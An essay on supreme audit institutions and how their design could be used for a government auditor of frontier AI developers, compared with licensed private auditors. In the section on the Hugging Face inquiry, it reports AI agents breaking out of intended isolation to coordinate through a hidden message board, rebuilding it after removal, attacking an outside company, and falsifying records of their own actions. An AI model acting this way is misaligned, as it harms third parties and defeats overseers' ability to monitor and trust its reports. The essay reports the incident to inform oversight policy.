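# Supreme Audit Institutions as a Model for a Government Auditor of Frontier AI Developers

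## What supreme audit institutions are and how they work

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's highest public audit body. It checks how the government raises and spends public money, whether officials follow the law, and whether public programmes work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this job in the United States, the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom and the Cour des comptes in France. Nearly all SAIs belong to the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which sets principles and standards for them. INTOSAI's statutes (2022) define an SAI as a public body, whatever its name or legal form, that holds a state's highest audit function by law and exercises it "in an independent manner".

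States have SAIs because the people who pay for government do not run it. Parliament approves a budget but sees little of how ministries then spend the money. Ministers can report on their own spending, but they have obvious reasons to make it look good. According to the World Bank's *Features and functions of supreme audit institutions*, the main purpose of an SAI is to oversee the management of public funds. It gives parliament and the public a factual account from someone who neither spent the money nor works for those who did.

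A similar gap exists between the public and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies make statements about what their models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but outsiders can check only some of those statements. One proposed remedy is a permanent state auditor, modeled on an SAI, with a legal right to examine the companies' records. States created SAIs to audit governments, and whether the design would also suit AI developers depends on how SAIs work.

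### The Lima and Mexico declarations

INTOSAI began in 1953, when 34 SAIs met in Cuba on the initiative of the head of the Cuban audit office, according to PASAI, the association of Pacific SAIs. It now has 195 full members, according to its *Members* page. The members are audit offices, not governments, and INTOSAI describes itself as a non-governmental organisation. A new auditor of AI companies would probably not qualify as a full member, since it would not hold its country's highest public audit function. It could still copy the members' design, which two declarations set out.

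In 1977, INTOSAI's congress in Peru adopted the Lima Declaration, whose central principle is independence. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019) states that an SAI can work objectively and effectively only if it is "independent of the audited entity" and the law protects it from outside pressure. The delegates conceded that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state. They asked for functional and organisational independence, established in the constitution and protected by a supreme court. The constitution should also set the procedure for removing an SAI's members. An SAI should be able to apply for money directly to the body that decides the national budget, so that a ministry under audit cannot withhold its funding.

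The Lima Declaration gives SAIs a right of access to "all records and documents relating to financial management" and the power to request any other information they consider necessary. The SAI chooses whether to work at the audited body's premises or its own. It must report its findings to parliament or another responsible public body every year and publish the report, although it must weigh disclosure against legally protected interests.

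The Lima Declaration also distinguishes pre-audit, a review before an act takes place, from post-audit, a review afterwards. Pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates a great deal of work and blurs responsibility, since officials can blame the auditor who approved a decision. The declaration therefore treats post-audit as indispensable for every SAI and lets each country decide whether to use pre-audit. An auditor of AI developers would face the same choice between examining a model before its release and examining the records later.

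Thirty years after the Lima Declaration, INTOSAI's congress in Mexico City turned the general demand for independence into eight principles. The table below summarizes the principles, and the full text is in INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration*.

| Mexico principle | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal framework | Legislation spells out the extent of the SAI's independence, and the state applies it in practice. |
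| 2. Independence of heads and members | They have long, fixed terms and immunity for their official acts. The process for appointing and removing them is independent of the executive. |
| 3. Broad mandate and full discretion | The SAI chooses its subjects and runs its audits without direction from legislature or executive. It normally audits how officials implement a policy and leaves the policy itself alone. |
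| 4. Access to information | The SAI has "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to the documents and information it needs. |
| 5. Right and duty to report | Nobody may restrict the SAI from reporting its results, and the law obliges it to report at least once a year. |
| 6. Content, timing and publication | The SAI decides what its reports contain and, unless the law sets a date, when they appear. It may publish them after formal delivery to the proper authority. |
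| 7. Follow-up | The SAI keeps its own system for checking that audited bodies "properly address" its recommendations, and sends follow-up reports to the legislature or the body's governing board. |
| 8. Autonomy and resources | The SAI manages its own budget. The executive does not control its resources, and the SAI can appeal to the legislature if they fall short. |

The access principle covers only what an SAI needs for its "statutory responsibilities", so an SAI with no legal task inside a private company has no right to that company's files, even though the principle calls for "unfettered" access. The reporting principle makes reporting a duty as well as a right, so an auditor cannot drop a finding in exchange for cooperation. The follow-up principle is weaker because it does not oblige the audited body to accept the SAI's advice. It does oblige the SAI to keep checking what became of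 that advice, and it puts the results before people who may have power to act.

The delegates in Mexico presented the detailed provisions as an ideal. They wrote in the preamble that "no SAI currently meets all of these application provisions", which is a reason not to read the table as a description of any real office.

### What legal force the declarations have

Both declarations are resolutions of a congress in which audit offices vote, so they don't bind states as a treaty would. INTOSAI therefore spent several years after the Mexico congress seeking recognition from the United Nations. In resolution 66/209 of December 2011, which INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* reprints in full, the General Assembly took note of both declarations "with appreciation" and encouraged states to apply their principles "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures". The Assembly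 repeated that language almost word for word in resolution 69/228 of December 2014, *Promoting and fostering the efficiency, accountability, effectiveness and transparency of public administration* (2015), and also encouraged states to give "due consideration" to the independence of their SAIs.

The two General Assembly resolutions encourage member states but do not bind them. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)*, the Assembly can make binding decisions on only a few matters, chiefly the UN's own budget, elections to its councils and the admission or suspension of members. Everything else it adopts is a recommendation. PASAI's *United Nations and Commonwealth Heads of Government Resolutions* states that UN resolutions bind all member states, which is wrong for these two, but it is right that SAIs can use them when they argue with their own governments.

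In November 2026 INTOSAI's Governing Board created a category of "Foundational Principles" and placed the Lima and Mexico declarations in it, which raised the Mexico declaration to the same rank as the Lima one, according to INTOSAI Journal's *INTOSAI Holds its 80th Governing Board Meeting at the Vienna Hofburg* (2026). The new ranking gives no SAI new powers, because those come from the constitution and statutes of its own country. The declarations describe what such laws ought to contain.

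### Three designs

SAIs come in three main designs. The United Kingdom has the parliamentary, or Westminster, design, which INTOSAI Journal's *Overview of the different models of SAIs* describes as an independent agency attached to Parliament that audits the government's accounts on Parliament's behalf. One person, the Comptroller and Auditor General, heads the National Audit Office and answers for its reports. The United States follows the same pattern, with a Comptroller General leading the GAO, which is part of the legislative branch. These offices find facts and make recommendations, but leave it to the legislature to press the government for a response.

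About fifty countries have an SAI that acts as a court as well as an auditor, by INTOSAI Journal's count, and the best-known example is the French Cour des comptes. According to its *Recueil de jurisprudence 2023* (2024), a single new liability regime has covered all public managers in France since January 1, 2023, with a special chamber of the court trying cases at first instance and a separate court hearing appeals. The public prosecutor attached to the Cour des comptes can bring cases before the chamber. Offences under the regime carry financial penalties, according to the French Constitutional Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2025-1148 QPC du 18 juillet 2025* (2025).

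The court holds the individual manager liable rather than the ministry. The chamber delivered 20 judgments in the regime's first two years, according to a presentation in the Direction générale des Finances publiques' *Responsabilité du gestionnaire public et Maîtrise des risques* (2025). That is a small number for a state the size of France. However, the court's prosecutors say in the Cour des comptes' *Dossier du participant* that the regime aims to make managers more responsible and prevent irregularities, and a count of judgments cannot measure deterrence.

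Germany uses the collegiate, or board, design. Its federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, makes its main decisions through groups of members and has no power to try or punish officials. In the usual form of a board, parliament appoints the members for a fixed term and the president is first among equals, according to the *Overview of Supreme Audit Institution (SAI) Models* (2022). The OECD's *Models of supreme audit institutions (SAIs)* notes that many writers consider the board design to be derived from the other two. It also notes that each country's choice of design usually reflects its priorities when it founded the office.

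An auditor of AI developers led by a single head could decide quickly, but a hostile government or company would need to pressure only one person. A board would be harder to capture but might be slower. A court could penalise an executive who broke a legal duty, but it would need rules precise enough to try a person under, and few rules about AI safety are that precise yet.

### Types of audit and degrees of assurance

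INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions "conform to established criteria". The criteria are the benchmarks, without which an auditor could offer only personal opinions. The standard distinguishes three types of audit.

A financial audit tests whether an organisation's accounts follow the applicable reporting rules and are free from material misstatement due to fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. A compliance audit tests whether an organisation followed the rules that govern it. INTOSAI's list of such rules includes laws, policies, established codes and "agreed terms", so a company could in principle be audited against its own published safety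 policy. A performance audit examines whether an activity is economical, efficient and effective, and looks for the causes where it is not.

Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the audited body measures itself and presents the result, and the auditor checks it. Every financial audit works this way, because the company or ministry draws up its own accounts first. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Performance audits normally work this way.

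The difference matters for what AI companies tell the public. A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour or its safeguards, or about the company's compliance with its own safety rules. An auditor could attest to the claim "We ran every test that our policy requires before release" much as it would to a set of accounts, by comparing the policy with the test records. But complete test records would not show whether the claim "This model cannot give useful help to someone building a biological weapon" is true. The auditor would have to judge whether the tests were good enough, or run others.

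Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives. INTOSAI recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states positively that the organisation complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor performs fewer procedures and states only that nothing came to their attention that suggested non-compliance. Readers who mistake this negative wording for a positive conclusion will overestimate what the auditor found.

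Auditors can also decline to give a clean opinion. A qualified opinion accepts everything except certain items. An adverse opinion means the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the failings are both material and pervasive. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, and the gap is equally serious, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The disclaimer gives auditors some leverage over a body that withholds its records, because the refusal appears in the published report.

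### A performance audit from start to finish

Suppose a transport ministry runs a bridge inspection programme, and the country's SAI, which follows the parliamentary model, wants to know whether the inspections find dangerous bridges in time.

The SAI chooses this subject itself. Parliament can ask for an audit, and the ministry can suggest a different subject, but under the Lima and Mexico declarations the SAI decides its own programme of work. It then agrees with the ministry on the scope, the access to data, the contact persons and the kind of report to expect. The auditors study how the inspection service works and where it is most likely to fail. They also consider fraud, such as inspectors who sign forms for bridges they never visited.

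The auditors next set the criteria. INTOSAI's standard requires them to consider whether criteria are relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective. For the bridges, the law may demand an inspection every two years, and an engineering code may define which cracks require closing a bridge. The auditors would not ask whether the country should build fewer bridges, because that is a policy question. Where no accepted benchmark exists, the auditors have to construct one from good practice and defend it, because an audited body that dislikes the result will attack the benchmark.

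Gathering evidence takes most of the time. The country has 4,000 bridges, so the auditors draw a sample of 200 and pull the inspection files. They interview inspectors, accompany some of them on site, and recalculate the ministry's figures for overdue inspections. They also hire two structural engineers to inspect 20 bridges again without seeing the original results. INTOSAI calls this last technique reperformance, and it is the one that can show whether the original inspections were any good. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the working papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor from outside the team to follow the reasoning. The SAI alone is responsible for the conclusions, even where it relied on the hired engineers.

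Suppose the auditors find that inspectors reached 95% of the bridges on time but missed serious cracks on four of the 20 that the engineers re-examined. The auditors share these preliminary findings with the ministry before they finish the report. If the ministry showed that two of the cracks appeared after its inspection, the auditors would correct the text. If it objected that 20 bridges is too small a sample, it would have a fair point, and the auditors would have to limit their conclusion or inspect more bridges. The audited body has a right to be heard, but the SAI decides what to publish after considering its reply.

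The final report sets out the audit's objectives, criteria and methods, any limits on its scope, its findings and its recommendations, such as a second inspector for older bridges. The SAI delivers the report to parliament and publishes it. A year or two later, the auditors return to see what the ministry has done. If it has done too little, they can report again, and a parliamentary committee can summon the minister. An SAI that is not a court cannot order anyone to close a bridge, but under the Lima Declaration it can also take a finding to the authority responsible for acting on it.

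### What SAIs audit, and what an AI auditor would need to see

SAIs normally audit public money and public bodies, but their remit extends to some private companies. The Lima Declaration covers firms in which the state has a substantial holding or a dominating influence, and private recipients' use of subsidies. The Mexico Declaration covers public money in the hands of any recipient "regardless of its legal nature". Reports on part-public companies must protect trade secrets. These provisions do not cover an AI developer that trains its models with private capital, except perhaps for work under government contracts or grants. National laws vary in how far they let SAIs go beyond these limits.

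SAIs have not so far taken up AI developers as a subject for audit. At their 2025 congress in Egypt, they discussed AI mainly as a tool for their own audits. INTOSAI's *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025) includes "the importance of auditing governments' use of AI", which concerns ministries that buy and run AI systems, but it does not mention the companies that build them.

An auditor of frontier AI developers would work from different records than an auditor of ministries. A developer's central activity is the training run, a continuous process of fitting a model to data using many chips. Each run leaves logs, code, intermediate copies of the model and cost records. Other parts of the company produce test results, incident reports and papers for the people who decide whether to release the model.

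| Records | What they would contain | What an auditor could ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and training logs | Chips in use, start and stop times, data sources, changes during the run, intermediate copies of the model | Did the company disclose all its large runs, and did each proceed as described? |
| Evaluation results | Every test of dangerous abilities and of behaviour, with the set-up, the failures and the results that stayed unpublished | Does the public summary match the full set of tests? |
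| Incident records | Internal reports of misuse, failed safeguards and models acting outside their limits, with dates | When did staff learn of a problem, and whom did they tell? |
| Security records | Logs of who had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), break-in tests, lists of known weaknesses | Did protection match what the company promised? |
| Board papers | Minutes, risk memos, objections from staff, release decisions | What did directors know when they approved a release? |

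Only the cost records in this collection look like the "financial management" documents named in the Lima Declaration, so a law for an AI auditor would have to explicitly list the other records. The cost records would still be useful because, if a company left a training run out of its disclosures, invoices from suppliers would normally show the chips and electricity for it. Public auditors already know how to compare a client's account with documents from third parties.

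## The case for a standing public auditor of AI developers

Outside auditors of frontier AI developers usually work by invitation. The company decides which records they see and for how long, and it can often remove passages from what they publish. A standing public auditor would have a legal right to the records, as an SAI does to a ministry's. The case for creating one is that there are few enough developers to make public auditing feasible, and that auditors have learned little when they depended on consent.

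### The design of the office

If a legislature applied the Lima and Mexico principles to AI developers, it would create an office roughly like this one.

| Feature | Design |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Compliance and performance audits of every company that trains models above a threshold in the statute, and checks of those companies' safety claims |
| Head | One person with a single term of about ten years, whom the executive cannot dismiss |
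| Budget | Money that the office requests directly from the legislature, with no fees or gifts from the companies it audits |
| Access | A statutory right to records, premises, staff and models, which a court can enforce |
| Choice of audits | The office sets its own programme. Legislators can ask for an audit, and companies cannot refuse one. |
| Reports | At least one public report to the legislature each year. Companies comment on drafts, but the office decides what to publish and gives legislators a confidential version where secrets matter. |
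| Powers it lacks | Licensing models, blocking releases and imposing fines |

A ten-year term would outlast two terms of a US president, so no president could count on waiting for the auditor to leave.

In the United States, the office would probably have to be in the legislative branch, either inside GAO or alongside it. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes the decision as the end of a ninety-year settlement. A president could now probably dismiss the head of an AI auditor in the executive branch, even during an audit of a company the president favoured.

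The lack of penalties is deliberate. As with pre-audit, an auditor who approved a model would share the blame for it, and so have a reason not to examine it closely afterwards. An auditor without a veto can still examine a model before release, but the developer does not have to wait for the auditor to finish.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law already proposes parts of this design. It asked Congress to require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable models before release. Much as in an SAI's audit of a ministry, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, analyses the blueprint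 provision by provision.

Under the blueprint, CAISI would be less independent than an SAI. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. Private firms hired by the developers would carry out the yearly compliance audits. Like an SAI, CAISI could not impose penalties, but it would lack the protected head and the free choice of audits that make an SAI's reports credible.

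Khan considers the lack of a veto the blueprint's weakest point on catastrophic risks, because disclosure does not stop a developer from releasing a model that an evaluator warned against, and liability comes only after the harm. The same objection applies to an SAI for AI. Supporters of an SAI can answer that a different body could hold the veto and act on the auditor's findings. Anthropic proposed such a veto the same month, in a framework that would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

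### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a public body should do the auditing by comparing nine auditing regimes, most of them American. They were airworthiness certification of aircraft, approval of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of company accounts, risk monitoring of securities, oversight of large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and among government contractors.

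The study rated each regime on the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a claim, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market. Several of these ratings used rough stand-ins, such as government secrecy classifications for the sensitivity of information. The study then compared the ratings with the share of the auditing that public bodies did themselves.

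Public bodies did a great deal of the auditing in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, where a failure could be catastrophic. Private parties did most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, where there are far more audits to do and mistakes cause less harm. Stein and his co-authors turned this pattern into a procedure for policymakers, who would choose an auditor by asking first how critical the audit is, then who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently.

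Applying the procedure to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings, because these tests expose dangerous information and need an independent judge. Private auditors under public oversight would do most governance and security audits, as well as standardised tests that need only a model's outputs.

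Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine regimes supports the proposed office only in part. They would have private firms check whether an organisation followed its own rules, which is what SAIs do best. The public bodies in their aviation and nuclear cases are also regulators with power over the companies they inspect. The comparison is therefore evidence for public auditors of the most dangerous systems, but not for auditors that cannot impose penalties. The evidence is also fairly weak, because they did not measure how well any of the regimes worked. They assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit the risks of its industry, and nine cases are too few to test that.

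They estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, and that testing for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. The staff would include software engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. For comparison, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. The public body would also need security clearances for its staff and access to developers' facilities, security systems and models, as well as to the findings of any private auditors.

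The paper describes these estimates as rough and scales them to a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, which has since grown. Still, the cost looks manageable. A staff of 300 at $300,000 each per year, including overheads, would cost $90 million a year. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects recruitment to be the harder problem, because the people who know how to evaluate frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and the government pays less. Hiring them would create a revolving door, which calls for rules on recusal and a waiting period before auditors can return to industry.

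Khan also makes the most direct argument for a government auditor. The US government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier AI labs, few enough for officials to assess directly. A government assessor could start work sooner than a new profession of private auditors, whom the state would first have to train and certify. It would also not depend on fees from the companies it assessed, and it could work more closely with the classified information that some tests require.

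The workload also depends on the number of models. Each lab releases several a year and uses others internally, and Khan accepts that a mixed system may become reasonable as these multiply. SAIs handle this problem by sampling. GAO does not audit every federal programme each year, and an AI auditor free to choose its subjects could examine one lab's security this year and another's incident records the next.

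Khan's argument also shows only that a government assessor would be independent of the developers. Governments buy AI systems and compete with other countries to have the best ones, so an auditor under a minister might treat a national champion leniently. An office that answers to the legislature is meant to be independent of both the developers and the executive.

### What developers disclose by consent

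GAO's work shows how much an SAI can learn from developers that are free to decline to take part. In October 2024, GAO published a study of how companies build generative AI, requested by two senators. Its staff reviewed company documents and interviewed representatives of eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The companies described their practices in general terms. They test models against benchmarks, employ people to attack the models, and write policies on privacy and safety. They gave no details about their training data beyond what was in their model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, and said the data were proprietary. They also did not share how they select and filter data to comply with their own policies. Without that information, the GAO staff wrote, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those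 processes".

GAO set out to describe the industry, not to audit it, so the study does not show what its staff could do with a mandate and more time. But comparing a company's conduct with its own policy is an ordinary compliance audit, and GAO had only the companies' descriptions to work with. GAO also reported, in another study of generative AI quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, that companies often disclose little about their training data, which makes the training difficult to evaluate.

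### The Hugging Face inquiry

A serious incident in July 2026 led to a much deeper voluntary audit. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) try to break into programs through known flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets.

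OpenAI had already seen part of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after an incident on July 4, the company found that agents had compromised the repository. It cleared their message board, fixed the flaw they were exploiting and resumed training. Two days later, the agents had rebuilt the board by another method. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

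OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the breach mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also gave access to three independent researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

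Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and they faked small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

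The three researchers also published the terms of their work in unusual detail. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates under study. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

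A public auditor would probably have started with the excluded questions of why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs would work. The agents' behaviour matters to researchers, but a legislature would want those questions answered first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The outside researchers did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

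An office that audited every developer could also have looked for similar behavior across companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have set up similar message boards in other incidents. Nobody working under an agreement with a single company can compare its records with those of its competitors.

The researchers' access was also limited. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, to fill gaps they had pointed out. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much fuller set only on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers.

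OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. The researchers state that they noted every redaction important to their conclusions, including one about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. A public auditor would have to budget for such costs, since it could not take gifts from a company under audit.

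The best evidence against auditing by consent is a footnote in the report. The researchers write that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important. But any auditor who needed to be invited back would feel the same pressure, and statutory access would remove it.

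The researchers got a good deal from OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. The company admitted them 16 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, gave them unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and supplied more data when they asked. They called its staff forthcoming. A compulsory audit might have begun later, and employees might have said less with a company lawyer beside them. But the next developer may not be as open, and a company with more to hide has more reason not to invite outside researchers.

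Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. These agents were taking part in an evaluation when they attacked a real company. An auditor who could act only after a mandatory report would have had no authority to investigate the breach. This is a strong argument for letting the office choose its own audits.

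Members of Congress had to ask for information in a letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published. They complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs and called for a full congressional investigation. With a standing auditor, they could have asked for a report from people who had read the logs.

### Whether employees can speak to an auditor

Records are rarely self-explanatory, so auditors also depend on staff who will tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that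 they had mishandled sensitive information.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

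In its statement, OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals was discouraging its employees from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the next outside investigator will find OpenAI's staff less forthcoming than Wijk and colleagues did, even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals.

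A statute could allow any employee to speak to the public auditor and show it records, regardless of the employee's contract or the company's confidentiality policy. In return, the auditor's staff would have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. If a public auditor had investigated the Hugging Face breach under such a law, OpenAI could not lawfully have dismissed Korbak for talking to the auditor's investigators. But the right would not have covered conversations with METR, a private body, or Balesni's work with other companies. It also would not protect anyone who mishandled information in some other way, which is what OpenAI alleges.

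How well the law protected employees would depend heavily on its wording. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents or violations of law. Khan objects that it does not define these categories precisely enough for a retaliation case, so employees would have to guess whether their concern qualified. If the law protected every honest communication with the auditor, they would not have to guess, because a court would only have to establish whom they had spoken to.

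The office could not enforce this protection, because it would have no power to fine a company or order it to rehire someone, so employees would need a court or a labour agency. Khan points to existing US whistleblower laws as templates, including rules that shift the burden of proof. Under such a rule, once an employee shows that talking to the auditor contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Subtler retaliation, such as a stalled promotion, is harder to prove. The auditor could reduce the risk of retaliation by routinely summoning staff for interviews, so that managers could not tell who had volunteered information and who had only answered questions.

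## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

A legislature could give the right of access to private firms instead of a public office. The state would license the firms and decide what an audit must cover, and each AI developer would hire one of them. Company accounts are audited in much the same way. In 2026 members of Congress drafted two bills on this model, and six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors even without a law.

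### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks. In INTOSAI's terms, the verification is an attestation engagement and the evaluation is closer to direct reporting.

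The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before anyone outside has access to it. An audit of only OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

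Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, so each finding would list its assumptions, and the auditor would withdraw it once those assumptions no longer held. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. An SAI that reports once a year would struggle to keep that schedule.

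### The four AI Assurance Levels

INTOSAI's two degrees of assurance show how confident an auditor is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which also show how much the auditor had to trust the company.

- **AAL-1** matches the best outside assessments that developers accept today. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
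- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. The audit also covers risks across the company. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** is the level at which an auditor can rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

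If a developer claimed that its staff use no untested models, an auditor at AAL-1 would mostly have to accept the company's own list of models. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the list with internal records and interviews. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not hidden a model from the audit.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to change that. A public auditor would face the same limit, because a statute can give it access to records but not a method for proving that they are complete. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably rank near AAL-1, since the researchers depended on what OpenAI gave them.

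### Why supporters prefer private auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that using private auditors would avoid "relying entirely on governments" for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Private firms can pay market salaries and hire or reorganise without waiting for a budget. The plan still relies partly on government, which must be able to judge whether the auditors are any good.

The capacity argument is the weakest of the three while there are only about five frontier labs, as Khan pointed out. The agility argument is stronger. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports licensed auditors because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Licence applicants would propose their own tests and methods, and the government would approve them. When models changed, an auditor could update its tests without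 waiting for Congress to amend the law.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing model, takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom member, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that the few independent labs working on the problem are far from having the science that serious oversight needs. Licensing would give these independent labs a steady market, and therefore a reason to invest in better tests.

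Licensing several private auditors would also avoid concentrating oversight in one institution. A single public auditor with a poor method would apply it to every developer. Several private auditors might catch what the others miss, but only if they checked each other's work, since each developer would normally have one auditor at a time. A hostile president would have to pressure several organisations instead of one, but a single official who granted all the licences could pressure every auditor at once.

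Some supporters have a stake in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its co-authors staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which could do such audits. These co-authors are also among the people who know most about evaluating AI models, so their interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

### The parallel with financial audits

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must hire and pay an independent accounting firm to audit its accounts. Until 2002, the accounting profession largely policed itself. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had also earned large consulting fees from Enron for years before it collapsed. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

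The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes the standards they must follow, and sends inspectors to read the working papers from a selection of their audits, but it does not audit companies itself. It can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. Its inspectors can also visit firms abroad, although some governments have refused to let them in.

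Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, which would make them legitimate. Because the nonprofit would be outside the civil service, it could work at the pace of the private sector.

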